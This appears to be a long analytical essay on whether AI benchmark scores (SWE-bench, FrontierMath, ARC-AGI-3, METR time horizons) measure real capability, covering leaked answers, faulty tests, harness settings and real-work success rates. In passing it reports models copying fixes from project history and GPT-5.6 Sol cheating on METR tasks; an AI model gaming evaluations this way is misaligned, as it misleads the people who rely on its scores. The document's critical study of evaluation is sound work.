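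The audit also found signs of leaked answers. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a new setting called "edit_only" that the issue didn't clearly ask for. The model's reasoning showed that it had memorized the setting from a later version of Django.

### Two faults with opposite effects

Leaked answers raise a score, and tests that reject correct solutions lower it, so the audit gave both camps an excuse. Long-timeline forecasters could say that the models had seen the answers, and short-timeline forecasters could say that the models had run out of tasks that anyone could pass. We can't tell from either excuse whether the score was too high or too low overall.

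In this invented example, a benchmark has 100 tasks, 20 of which have faulty tests that a model can pass only if it has memorized the official fix. A model scores 80. The table shows two ways that could happen.

| | Small leak | Large leak |
|---|---|---|
| Sound tasks solved by ability | 72 of 80 | 48 of 80 |
| Other sound tasks passed from memory | 2 | 20 |
| Faulty tasks passed from memory | 6 | 12 |
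| Score | 80 | 80 |
| Score if every test were sound and nothing had leaked | 90 | 60 |

An auditor would find leaked answers and 20 faulty tests in both cases, but the score is 10 points too low in one and 20 points too high in the other.

The leading model on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 scored 80.9%, failing about 95 tasks. Faulty tests could have caused as many as 82 of those failures, so the score might have been up to 16 points too low. Mythos Preview failed only about 30 tasks, so faulty tests can have lowered its score by no more than about 6 points. Faulty tests become a weaker excuse for short-timeline forecasters as scores rise, because there are fewer failures to explain.

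Mythos Preview must also have passed at least 51 of the 82 faulty tasks. It may have memorized the fixes or guessed what the tests required, or OpenAI's reviewers may have wrongly judged some tasks nearly impossible.

To check for memorisation, Anthropic had a Claude model estimate how likely each solution was to come from memory, then dropped every task that looked suspicious for any of the models being compared. At the main threshold, this removed 8–15% of the tasks in three versions of SWE-bench, and Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 points on any of them. Its original lead on SWE-bench Verified was 13.1 points. The summary of the system card concludes that memorisation isn't the main reason for the improvement, but it also mentions a pattern that would fit Mythos Preview having memorised some of the harder problems. The comparison is better evidence about the lead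 than about either model's score, since both models may have benefited from leaks that the check missed.

Leaks can't plausibly explain most of the rise since 2024. The score rose by 60.7 points from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview. If we subtract 11.2 points, the largest drop that Chen and colleagues found on the full set, and another 10 for the faulty tasks that Mythos Preview passed, about 39 points remain. This probably subtracts too much, because the two deductions likely overlap and we assume that leaks didn't help GPT-4o. The estimate is still rough, because Chen and colleagues tested weaker models. Sceptics have a better case about the last 13 points, since leaks and faulty tests could have an effect about that large. These figures don't show whether a model that passes such tests can do a programmer's job.

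### SWE-bench Pro and FrontierMath

In February OpenAI advised developers to switch to SWE-bench Pro, which shows fewer signs of leaks. The benchmark has 731 public tasks in four programming languages, according to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. By July OpenAI had withdrawn the advice. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. A review using AI agents found 200 broken tasks, and a separate review by software engineers found 249.

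This time the auditors also looked for tests that accept incomplete fixes, which make scores too high. The agents considered this the main fault in 4.1% of all tasks, and the engineers in 9.4%. So even the test faults don't all shift scores in the same direction.

The best score on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The top model passed about 587 tasks, but by the agents' count only 531 tasks in the benchmark are sound, so it must have passed at least 56 broken ones. By the engineers' count, it must have passed at least 105. Lenient tests could explain about 30 of the 56, or 69 of the 105. For the rest, the model may have remembered the fix, found it in the project's history or guessed what the tests required. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark from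 its rankings because some models were copying fixes from the history.

Unpublished questions avoid some of these problems, but not errors in the answers. FrontierMath is a set of very hard maths problems that Epoch AI commissioned from mathematicians. Epoch AI once estimated that about 1 in 20 of the problems had errors. In May 2026, its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third, and the final figure was 42%. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, leaving 338. According to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, scores rose across the board and the rankings stayed broadly similar.

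High FrontierMath scores can also be explained away by saying that the answers leaked. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned 300 of the questions and has the solutions to all but 50. When Epoch corrected wrong answers in the benchmark, any model that had memorised them would have lost marks, but overall scores went up. Models therefore probably hadn't memorised many of the wrong answers, but they could still have seen leaked answers that were right all along.

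### Did anyone question a welcome score?

Most of the people who found these faults were developers and testers, not forecasters, so the record is only indirect evidence of how fair each camp has been. OpenAI, whose products look better when scores are high, first complained about unfair tests when its model was scoring 16%, and again when progress had stalled. In February it had engineers review only tasks that o3 often failed. The timing and choice of tasks look selective, but OpenAI also reported leaks in its own model and questioned SWE-bench Pro while scores there were rising fast. Its delay is harder to defend, since it had warned about contamination 18 months before it stopped reporting the scores.

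*SWE Atlas* notes that Anthropic left out tasks that showed signs of memorisation when it reported its main scores for Opus 4.7.

Research on leaks naturally focuses on high scores. Zhang and colleagues were even-handed in reporting that the best models had little or no gap. Sceptics who cite the February audit as evidence of leaks should also accept its findings about the tests and stop treating the low 2024 scores as accurate. GPT-4o's score doubled when OpenAI removed the tasks its reviewers considered unfair.

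| Explanation | Stated before the result? | Separately testable? | What did the test find? | Applied to welcome results too? | Predicted anything new? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked answers raised the score | Yes, OpenAI warned of this in August 2024 | Yes, by asking for answers from memory or disguising the code | Models had seen some tasks, and three smaller models lost 6 to 11.2 points on disguised code | Yes, by OpenAI and Anthropic, which checked their own models | Yes, that the disguise would do no harm on newer tasks, and it didn't, though only one model took that test |
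| Faulty tests lowered the score | Yes, also in August 2024 | Yes, by having engineers review the tests | At least 82 of the 500 tasks had serious faults, but they can have cost Mythos Preview at most 6 points | In part, OpenAI reviewed only frequent failures in February but also looked for lenient tests in July | Not for this benchmark, since nobody has published scores on a corrected version |
| Models copied fixes from the project's history (SWE-bench Pro) | Not clearly | Yes, by deleting the history | Artificial Analysis found that some models did | It applies only to successes | Yes, that scores would fall without the history |
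| Wrong answers lowered scores on FrontierMath | Yes, but Epoch had estimated 1 problem in 20 | Yes, by checking the answers | Errors in 42% of problems | Yes, Epoch corrected the whole set for every model | Yes, that scores would rise after the corrections, and they did |

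## ARC-AGI-3 and the dispute over test software, 2026

A benchmark with sound tasks and secret answers can still give a misleading score, because the harness affects what the model can do. ARC-AGI-3 is the clearest example so far. Its best score rose from 0.5% to 99.9% in less than six months, and the last 37 points came from running the same model in a different harness.

### The games and the score

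ARC Prize released the test in March 2026. It has 135 small games, described in the paper *ARC-AGI-3*. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win. The first level is easy, and in later levels the player must combine what they have learned.

Anyone can play 25 of the games. ARC Prize keeps the rest private and made them harder, with less overlap between their rules and those of the public games. It tests commercial models on 55 of them, the semi-private set, and saves the other 55 for its contest.

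The score depends on how many actions a player takes. If the human baseline for a level is *h* actions and a model completes it in *a*, then:

level score = (*h* / *a*)²

The baseline is roughly the median number of actions taken by the people who completed the level. A model that takes 100 actions where the baseline is 10 gets 1% for that level, and an unfinished level gets nothing. ARC Prize caps the score for finishing in very few actions. It counts only actions in the game, so a model can think for any length of time before each one without lowering its score. Later levels carry more weight. In a five-level game, the first level is worth 1/15 of the total and the last 5/15.

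These rules make very low scores hard to interpret. A model that completed the first level of every such game in three times the baseline number of actions, and then got stuck, would score (1/3)² × 1/15, or about 0.7%. No leading model scored that high at release; the best, Claude Opus 4.6, got 0.50%, according to the paper's April revision. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* had earlier reported a best score of 0.37% and described a stricter baseline, the second-best of ten players.

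ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported, "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%." The 100% means that people can solve every game, but ARC Prize kept a game even if only two of the ten people who tried it finished. OpenAI later estimated from ARC Prize's records that the average tester scored 48%, which is the score for finishing every level in 1.44 times the baseline number of actions. The models were still far behind, but the gap between them and the average tester was about half what the announcement suggested.

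### Why ARC Prize kept the harness simple

ARC Prize wanted to measure the models, not the skill of people who write software, called harnesses, for the test. It had hired researchers to build harnesses for three of the public games and then tried them on games the researchers hadn't seen. With a harness from Duke University, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on one game. On another it scored 0% with or without the harness. ARC Prize concluded that hand-made strategies don't carry over to new games, and gave every model the same short prompt and no tools.

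But besides supplying strategy, the Duke harness let the model run code to look up its earlier moves, so the harness's success is partly evidence about memory. The paper calls managing the history of a game a central challenge, because the large grids quickly reach the limit on how much text a model can take in at once.

ARC Prize at first blamed the low scores on faults in the models' thinking. Its staff reviewed 160 replays for *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* and found three common faults. Models saw what an action did but didn't work out the general rule. They mistook games for Tetris, Frogger or Breakout. They also sometimes finished a level without learning how the game worked. In one game, Anthropic's Opus 4.7 completed the first level in 37 actions with a wrong theory of what clicking did, then never recovered on the second.

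OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8%, about 18 times GPT-5.5's score. In *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, Alberto called this both scandalously bad and scandalously good, since people did far better and every earlier model had done far worse. He added that, by simple extrapolation of the trend, models would saturate the test by the end of the year.

### OpenAI's two settings

On 29 July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* attributed much of Sol's poor performance to the harness. Sol writes private reasoning before each visible reply. In ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI keeps that reasoning for later turns, and it trains its models the same way. The official harness deleted the reasoning after every action. Sol could still see its past moves and the brief notes in its replies, but not the plans and deductions behind them, so it had to work out the game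 again each time.

The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. A grid has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the history could hold at most 42 grids. In a long game, a model would lose the results of its first experiments.

OpenAI changed both settings. It kept the reasoning, and instead of deleting old messages, it used compaction, which summarises a long history so the model can continue from the summary. Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while Sol used about a sixth as many output tokens.

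OpenAI had an obvious interest in this result, because Claude Opus 5 had just taken the record with 30.2%. The 38.3% also came from the public games, which ARC Prize excludes from official scores because developers can prepare for them. Sol's 7.8% came from the harder semi-private set, so the settings alone don't explain the difference between the two scores. For the same reason, The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* was wrong to compare Sol's 38.3% directly with Opus 5's 30.2%.

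Familiarity with the public games can't easily explain the gain, though, since the same model played the same games both times. One lucky game couldn't explain it either, because a 25-point rise in the average over 25 games is equivalent to full marks on about six of them. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026), which also compares harnesses on these games, cautions that one average being higher than another doesn't establish that the difference is statistically significant. A rerun by someone other than OpenAI would have been more convincing, as would separate results for the two settings, which OpenAI reported only in combination.

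The explanation fits some of ARC Prize's earlier findings better than others. A model that has lost its reasoning will struggle to carry a lesson from one level to the next, but it's less clear why that would make it mistake a game for Breakout. Several of the clearest examples also came from Opus 4.7, but OpenAI tested only its own model.

Chollet largely accepted OpenAI's point. The Decoder reports that he objected to harnesses built for the benchmark, but not to general settings that every customer can use. He acknowledged that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue", which he thought acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost. This was less of a retreat than it might seem, because *ARC-AGI-3* had predicted that the best harness ideas would end up inside the companies' own products, as happened with step-by-step reasoning. The paper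 had also said that the format in which models received the games wasn't limiting them, which now looked doubtful.

### ARC Prize tests GPT-6 Astra

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, ARC Prize ran both set-ups itself on the semi-private games. It calls the plain one the Standard harness. The other, the Provider Adapter, keeps a model's private reasoning and compacts long histories, the same two changes OpenAI had made in July. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores:

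| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The adapter helped at every level of effort. On games Astra solved in both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens in total with the adapter and finished about 3.7 times faster. OpenAI had reported the same pattern for Sol, and the benchmark's owner then found it with a new model on games the public couldn't see.

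TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points to the bottom row, where Astra with no reasoning effort scored 34 points higher in the adapter than it did at maximum effort in the Standard harness. TNW concludes that the software mattered more than the amount of reasoning. But every score in the adapter is close to 100%, so more reasoning could add almost nothing there. In the Standard harness, going from low effort to maximum added 45 points.

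Oddly, Astra did better there with no effort than with low effort. Without private reasoning, it may have written more of its thinking in its visible replies, which the Standard harness keeps. That would support OpenAI's explanation, but ARC Prize doesn't say why it happened.

*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) proposes a different explanation, that performance on ARC-AGI-3 depends on how well models perceive the games, not how well they plan. This may be true of other systems, but it is a poor explanation for the difference between Astra's two scores, because the adapter changes what the model remembers, not how it receives a grid.

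The headline of TNW's article goes too far in crediting the harness "not the model". OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement had set Astra's 99.9% beside Sol's 7.8%, which mixes a change of model with a change of harness. There are two ways to divide the credit for that rise of 92 points:

- If we change the model first, Astra in the Standard harness adds 54.9 points and the adapter adds the other 37.2. The new model gets about 60% of the credit.
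- If we change the harness first, we have to guess at Sol's score with the adapter, because nobody appears to have published one for the semi-private games. If the adapter had tripled it, as on the public games, Sol would have reached about 22%. The new model would then have added the remaining 77 points, or about 84% of the rise.

Either way, most of the rise came from the model. TNW concedes this later in its article, where it calls 62.7% against 7.8% the fair comparison and an enormous jump. It also admits that its launch coverage compared 99.9% with 7.8% without mentioning the harness.

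### Which score measures the model?

ARC Prize says it uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies under the same conditions, and the adapter to measure how well a model does with the features its maker designed for it. It now publishes both.

The best argument for the Standard score is that the harness still lets a model remember things. The official prompt tells the model that its whole reply will carry over to the next turn, so it can keep information by writing it down. Deciding what to keep is part of learning an unfamiliar game. Astra was much better at this than earlier models, and invented a compact notation for its notes. One short line recorded the turn, the player's coordinates, what the player was carrying and which way it faced. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under these conditions, and at 62.7% Astra couldn't yet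 do so reliably.

The best argument for the adapter is that human testers remembered their earlier thoughts between moves without having to write them down. Removing earlier reasoning from a model trained to rely on it tests how well the model copes with an unusual handicap. The adapter also contains no advice about the games. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* calls the adapter proprietary and inaccessible to rival developers, whereas TNW says it uses documented features that any developer can call. Both descriptions are partly right, since anyone who builds on OpenAI's models can use the features, but Anthropic can't run Claude with them.

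For arguments about timelines, the adapter score better shows what people could do with Astra in September 2026, because the short-timeline hypothesis is about systems, which can include a memory. The Standard scores are better for measuring the pace of progress. Plotting 0.5%, 7.8% and then 99.9% on one line wrongly attributes the effect of a software change to a change of model.

Other companies' models also gain from better harnesses. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that its toolkit for building agents raised Opus 5's score from 30.16% to 99.95%, and TNW reports that Nvidia built a harness with which Opus 5 cleared every level. Strands Agents was promoting its own product, and ARC Prize's run of Astra is stronger evidence. If these results hold up on private games, they suggest that Opus 5 had much of the needed ability before Astra came out.

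### An AGI era?

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters at the launch that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). He suggested that people might later date the creation of AGI to about this time, and perhaps to this model. He cited Astra's skill at operating a computer as well as the games. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, wrote that AGI had arrived.

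OpenAI used its July explanation selectively. If deleting the reasoning had made Sol look much worse than it was, Sol's 7.8% was a poor figure to compare with Astra's adapter score. OpenAI still put the two scores together in its launch table, along with Opus 5's 30.2%. It wrote in a footnote that Astra had run with two changed settings that didn't specifically target ARC-AGI-3, but didn't give a Standard score for Astra there.

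Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, accused OpenAI of "benchmaxxing", or rerunning tests under different conditions until the number improves, in response to several figures that OpenAI had revised around the launch. The ARC-AGI-3 score was 98.6% in a draft sent to reporters and 99.9% in the published announcement. In ARC Prize's table, Astra scored 98.6% at maximum effort and 99.9% at high effort, and OpenAI's policy was to report the best score at any effort. Picking the best of six settings can therefore explain the 1.3-point gain, which is very small next to the 37 points from the harness.

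Critics who discount Astra's 99.9% because of the harness should also discount the low scores from the spring. The March models may have been better at learning new games than those scores suggested, but they were probably still bad at it. Opus 4.6 scored 0.5%, and would have reached only 1.5% if its score had tripled as Sol's did.

ARC Prize declined to call Astra AGI, noting that it had said at launch that saturating the benchmark would not prove AGI. Chollet had said much the same in 2024 about the first ARC test. This makes it hard to accuse ARC Prize of moving the goalposts, although it had invited people, in its launch slogan, to read the low scores as a measure of how far AI was from human intelligence.

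It also acknowledged a failed prediction. Before the release, its staff expected AI to remain less efficient than people in its use of actions. They thought even a model that solved a game might need far more trial and error than a person. But once a leading model has learned how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as people do. With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Because Astra needed less experience than people in these games, sceptics can no longer assume that AI always needs more to learn something new.

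The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 a game, far more than the roughly $13 ARC Prize had paid people for each game they attempted. Sceptics also complained about the cost of o3, but that complaint was resolved as prices fell.

Training is harder to rule out as an explanation. ARC Prize suspects that developers trained earlier models, by accident or on purpose, on huge numbers of puzzles resembling its first two tests. As evidence, *ARC-AGI-3* cites a Gemini model that used the tests' code for colours although the prompt never mentioned it. Developers could also invent thousands of games like the 25 public ones. ARC Prize made the private games different to guard against this, but OpenAI's assurance about not targeting the benchmark covers only the two settings, not Astra's training data.

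The games also leave out much of what makes real work difficult. ARC Prize points out that the same action in the same situation always has the same result, and that every level has a definite way to win. An employee often has to decide what would count as success, or deal with people who change their minds. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that the test covers only one part of intelligence, and that he was confident Astra would fail at trivial things an eight-year-old can do. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney objected that the definition of AGI isn't stable enough for any score to show whether it has been achieved.

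Results on other tests were mixed. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 64.6% on a set of scientific computing tasks, compared with Sol's 22.4%, and more than doubled Sol's score on business workflows. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests, Astra scored just 0.3 points higher than Sol, at 61.2. Live Science reported that Astra ranked below Sol on a benchmark of workplace tasks from 44 occupations. The jump on ARC-AGI-3 was real even in the Standard harness, but a forecaster who expected equal gains on every kind of work would have been wrong.

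| Explanation | Stated before the result? | Separately testable? | What did the test find? | Applied to welcome results too? | Predicted anything new? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The official harness held models back | After Sol's 7.8%, but five weeks before Astra's release | Yes, by running the same model in both harnesses | Sol rose from 13.3% to 38.3% in OpenAI's test, and Astra from 62.7% to 99.9% in ARC Prize's | No, OpenAI's launch table compared Astra in the adapter with Sol in the official harness | Yes, that the same settings would help other models, and they helped Astra |
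| Astra's score came from the harness, not the model | In part, ARC Prize had warned about harnesses built for the test | Yes, by running Astra in the Standard harness | Astra still scored 62.7% there, against Sol's 7.8% | Rarely, since it also makes the low scores from the spring less damaging | No |
| Saturating the test doesn't prove AGI | Yes, at launch, by ARC Prize's account | In part, by comparing the score with other tests and with real work | Large gains on some other tests, almost none on the Artificial Analysis index | In part, ARC Prize had presented low scores as a gap between AI and people | Yes, Walsh predicted that Astra would fail at things a child can do, which remains unchecked |

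## Task length on benchmarks and in real work

Unlike most jobs, the games in ARC-AGI-3 always have a definite way to win. METR uses tasks that are more like a programmer's job, and reports how long a task each model can handle. Benjamin Todd, who founded 80,000 Hours, called METR's chart of the results the most important graph in AI. By the spring of 2026, the chart showed the best model handling tasks that take a person two working days. That autumn, internal figures from OpenAI and Google suggested that their agents could reliably handle only tasks of about 15 minutes.

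Both could be accurate. Whether they conflict depends on construct validity, which *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines as the degree to which a benchmark score provides evidence for claims about what it is supposed to measure. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, a generally valid test of school maths, but they are less sure what it shows about logical reasoning. Similarly, METR's figure might accurately measure how models do on self-contained programming tasks but be a poor guide to how they would do a researcher's job.

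### How METR builds a time horizon

1. Skilled people do the tasks, and METR records how long they take. The original suite combined a few machine-learning research problems, about 100 challenges in programming, cybersecurity and reasoning, and some quick computer tasks.
2. Each model attempts the tasks without help, which gives it a success rate on each one.
3. METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that shows the success rate falling as tasks get longer for people.
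4. The point where the curve crosses 50% is the model's time horizon.

The hours are a person's working time, and the model itself may need only minutes. If *t* is the human time for a task, *h* is the 50% horizon and *b* is how steeply success falls with length, the curve is:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*b*)

METR also publishes an 80% horizon. Setting P to 0.8 makes (*t* / *h*)^*b* equal to 1/4, so the 80% horizon is *h* divided by 4^(1/*b*). For example, a model with an *h* of 16 hours and a *b* of 1 would succeed on half of 16-hour tasks, 80% of four-hour tasks and 20% of 64-hour tasks. With a shallower curve, where *b* is 0.66, the 80% horizon would be about two hours. Two models with the same 50% horizon can therefore differ a lot in how reliably they complete shorter tasks.

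### The end of the ruler

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228, but models soon reached the limit of what it could measure. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of about five hours, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about 12. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, advises against taking the second figure literally in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 hours to 66, because the suite has few very long tasks and METR had to guess how long a person would need for many of them. The newsletter Understanding AI concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of those months was real or a statistical artefact. METR then put Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at 16 hours or more, and warned that its tasks can't reliably measure anything beyond 16 hours.

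In June 2026, METR's estimate of the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it scored attempts in which the model had cheated. The estimate was 11.3 hours if those attempts counted as failures, more than 270 hours if they counted as successes, and 71 hours under a third scoring method. METR didn't consider any of the three robust. An employer should probably use the lowest, because a model that cheats hasn't done the work. But the model might have been able to do the task honestly, so the lowest figure may understate its ability. The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, a difference of four and a half doublings, or a year and a half of progress even at the fast pace of one doubling every four months.

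### What the tasks leave out

METR uses tasks that software can score. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that METR's own paper lists this as one of five systematic differences between its tasks and real ones. Understanding AI adds that real tasks are often intertwined with other tasks and other people, and that sometimes nobody is sure what needs doing.

Automatic scoring may matter more than the other differences. Developers can also use it in training, so they can most easily improve models on the kind of task METR can include. This is a reason to expect models to do better on the benchmark than in real work, perhaps by a wider margin each year, though it doesn't show that they do.

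The emptysqua.re review *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* states the same worry as a prediction. The reviewer is sure that within five years models will succeed half the time at month-long tasks that come with a test oracle, which is a reliable check on whether the model's work is correct. Most software work has no such check. METR found evidence of this when it asked the maintainers of several projects to judge fixes that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the fixes.

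Gary Marcus objects that the chart covers only software. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he writes that it doesn't show Mythos can do most things people do in 16 hours, let alone do them reliably. He's right, and a 50% success rate doesn't imply reliability. But many short-timeline forecasts depend on automating AI research, which is largely writing code and running experiments. For those forecasts, it matters more whether the horizon overstates what models can do in that work.

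People were asking a version of this question well before the companies published any figures. In May 2025, when the horizon was about an hour, Epoch AI asked in *Where is my ten minute AGI* why models hadn't automated more work if they could do most hour-long tasks. Writing an email, for example, usually takes much less than an hour, yet billions of people still do it every day.

### The developer trial

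METR had meanwhile measured the effect of AI on real work directly. Between February and June 2025, it ran a randomised trial in which 16 programmers worked on 246 tasks in large open-source projects they had contributed to for five years on average. For each task, METR decided at random whether they could use AI tools. When they could, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

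The developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%. AI made them 19% slower, with a confidence interval from about 2% to 39%. After finishing, they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. Because each developer did some tasks with AI and some without, differences between fast and slow programmers can't explain the result.

METR looked for reasons for the slowdown. The developers knew their code so well that the models were little help. The projects were large and had unwritten standards that weren't available to the models, and the developers discarded or reworked much of the models' output. *Long Tasks and Experienced Open Source Dev Productivity* (2025), by the trial's co-author Joel Becker, also discusses whether the developers were familiar enough with Cursor, and the possibility of a J-curve, in which people slow down while they learn a new tool and speed up later. The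 one developer with more than 50 hours' experience of Cursor worked faster with it, which fits the J-curve but isn't enough evidence to establish it.

The slowdown conflicts less with the time horizon than it first appears to. The best models then had a 50% horizon of about an hour, and the tasks in the trial took about two hours on average, so the benchmark itself implied that a model working alone would usually fail. The developers also already knew the projects, and newcomers would have needed longer. The trial is strong evidence against relying on people's impressions, because the developers misjudged the effect by about 39 percentage points and got its direction wrong.

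METR started a second trial in August 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. Developers who had returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval: 38% less to 9% more), and new recruits took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no effect. METR considered both results unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants held back tasks they didn't want to risk having to do without it. AI probably helps most on those tasks, so the true saving was probably larger. METR had also cut the pay, which changed who signed up, and it struggled to time people who ran several agents at once.

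A long-timeline forecaster who still cites the 19% slowdown is therefore describing the tools of early 2025. The second trial can't show how large the benefit has become, and a trial of this design may no longer be able to measure it, because the people it needs won't give up the tools.

### Success rates inside the companies

Both trials measured people working with AI, but a comparison with METR's horizon requires knowing how often agents finish real tasks on their own. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* gave the first detailed figures from inside an AI company. An AI classifier reviewed requests that OpenAI's researchers had made to coding agents, estimated how long each task would have taken a person, and judged whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI left out requests with an uncertain outcome. Success rates had generally risen since January, but among successful tasks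 estimated to take a person four to eight hours, more than half had needed at least one human intervention.

OpenAI's November update, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, estimated that agents' success on tasks of two to four hours had risen from 23% in March to 46% in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours from 13% to 35%. Success also varied widely by kind of work. Agents succeeded on 79% of requests to monitor a training run, 35% of requests to launch one, and 25% of requests to write code for the systems that run finished models.

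Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist, drew the most sceptical conclusion from these figures. Naam (2026) had already questioned, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, whether AI was about to improve itself explosively. In November, Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* estimated that agents reach 80% success on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The Google figure is based on Naam's reading of a chart that the company published with its model Gemini 4 Argon.

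He compared these with the horizons he would expect on METR's benchmark. METR hadn't measured the newest models, so he estimated their horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index, using the rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with every five points on the index. The estimates were roughly nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times the real-work figure, and roughly six hours for Google, 41 times the real-work figure. The longest 80% horizon on the METR chart he shows is four hours, for Mythos Preview. He is therefore comparing company data with an extrapolation, which could account for some of the gap.

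The 16 minutes is also Naam's own adjusted figure. He raised OpenAI's number to allow for requests that were ambiguous or impossible and for faults in the tools the agents used. Some such allowance is necessary, because an 80% horizon is extremely sensitive to tasks that nobody could do. Take the model from the earlier example, with horizons of 16 hours at 50% and four hours at 80%, and mix in some impossible tasks:

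| Share of impossible tasks | Measured 50% horizon | Measured 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 hours | 4 hours |
| 10% | 12.8 hours | 2 hours |
| 20% | 9.6 hours | None, however short the task |

METR's suite largely avoids this problem because its designers chose tasks with a definite solution. A company's daily requests aren't chosen that way, and nobody outside OpenAI can check what share of them was impossible. Naam writes that this uncertainty doesn't change his overall conclusions much.

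His figure can be checked roughly against OpenAI's unadjusted numbers. If we treat the two ranges of task length as single points at 2.8 and 5.7 hours, METR's formula gives a curve for each month:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | about 50 minutes | about 2.2 hours |
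| Implied 80% horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

The October curve also gives 16 minutes. The match is partly luck, since the curve has to be extended to tasks a tenth as long as those it was fitted to, but it suggests that Naam's adjustments aren't the only reason the horizon is short. Real-work horizons at OpenAI seem far shorter than the benchmark implies.

### Three replies

Defenders of the benchmark can first point out that METR timed skilled testers who were new to the code, while a company's own staff know theirs well. Naam accepts that an expert might be up to ten times faster, and that both METR and the team behind AI 2027, a well-known scenario of rapid automation, had acknowledged the problem. A tenfold difference would reduce the gaps of 33 and 41 to about three and four.

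It is unclear how much of the tenfold correction applies, because OpenAI's September post mentions only the time that "a human" would take, and its classifier may or may not have estimated an expert's time. The correction also shortens METR's horizons. If experts are ten times faster than METR's testers, a 16-hour horizon corresponds to less than two hours of an expert's work, and nobody should describe it as two days of an employee's time.

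The second reply is that researchers hand over harder and vaguer tasks as models improve, which would hide some of the progress. OpenAI observed a shift towards longer and higher-level tasks. Sorting tasks by length controls for only part of this, because two-hour requests can still differ in how vague they are. But the mix could equally have changed in the agents' favour. OpenAI also found large increases in requests for technical help and for monitoring runs, which agents do best. Suppose researchers ask only for monitoring, where agents succeed 79% of the time, and for the code on which they succeed 25% of the time. If monitoring rises from 20% of requests to 60%, overall success rises from 36% to 57% without any improvement in the agents. OpenAI warned that changes in what researchers delegate might explain part of the rise.

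The last reply is that the gap is real but doesn't matter much. If real-work horizons are always 33 times shorter than benchmark horizons but double just as fast, they reach any given length five doublings later. That is a delay of about 20 months if horizons double every four months, or about three years if they double every seven months, as METR first estimated.

Naam finds this argument strong, and notes that even a hundredfold difference is only seven doublings. But he argues that the lines aren't parallel. He finds that at 80% success, OpenAI's real-work horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than either the benchmark trend or the AI 2027 scenario would predict.

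The forecast shifts by about six years depending on who is right. Raising the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time from 16 minutes to one working month, or 160 hours, takes a little over nine doublings. If each doubling takes four months, agents would get there in late 2029, in time for the short-timeline hypothesis. If each takes a year, they would get there around the start of 2036.

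### A constant gap or a widening one

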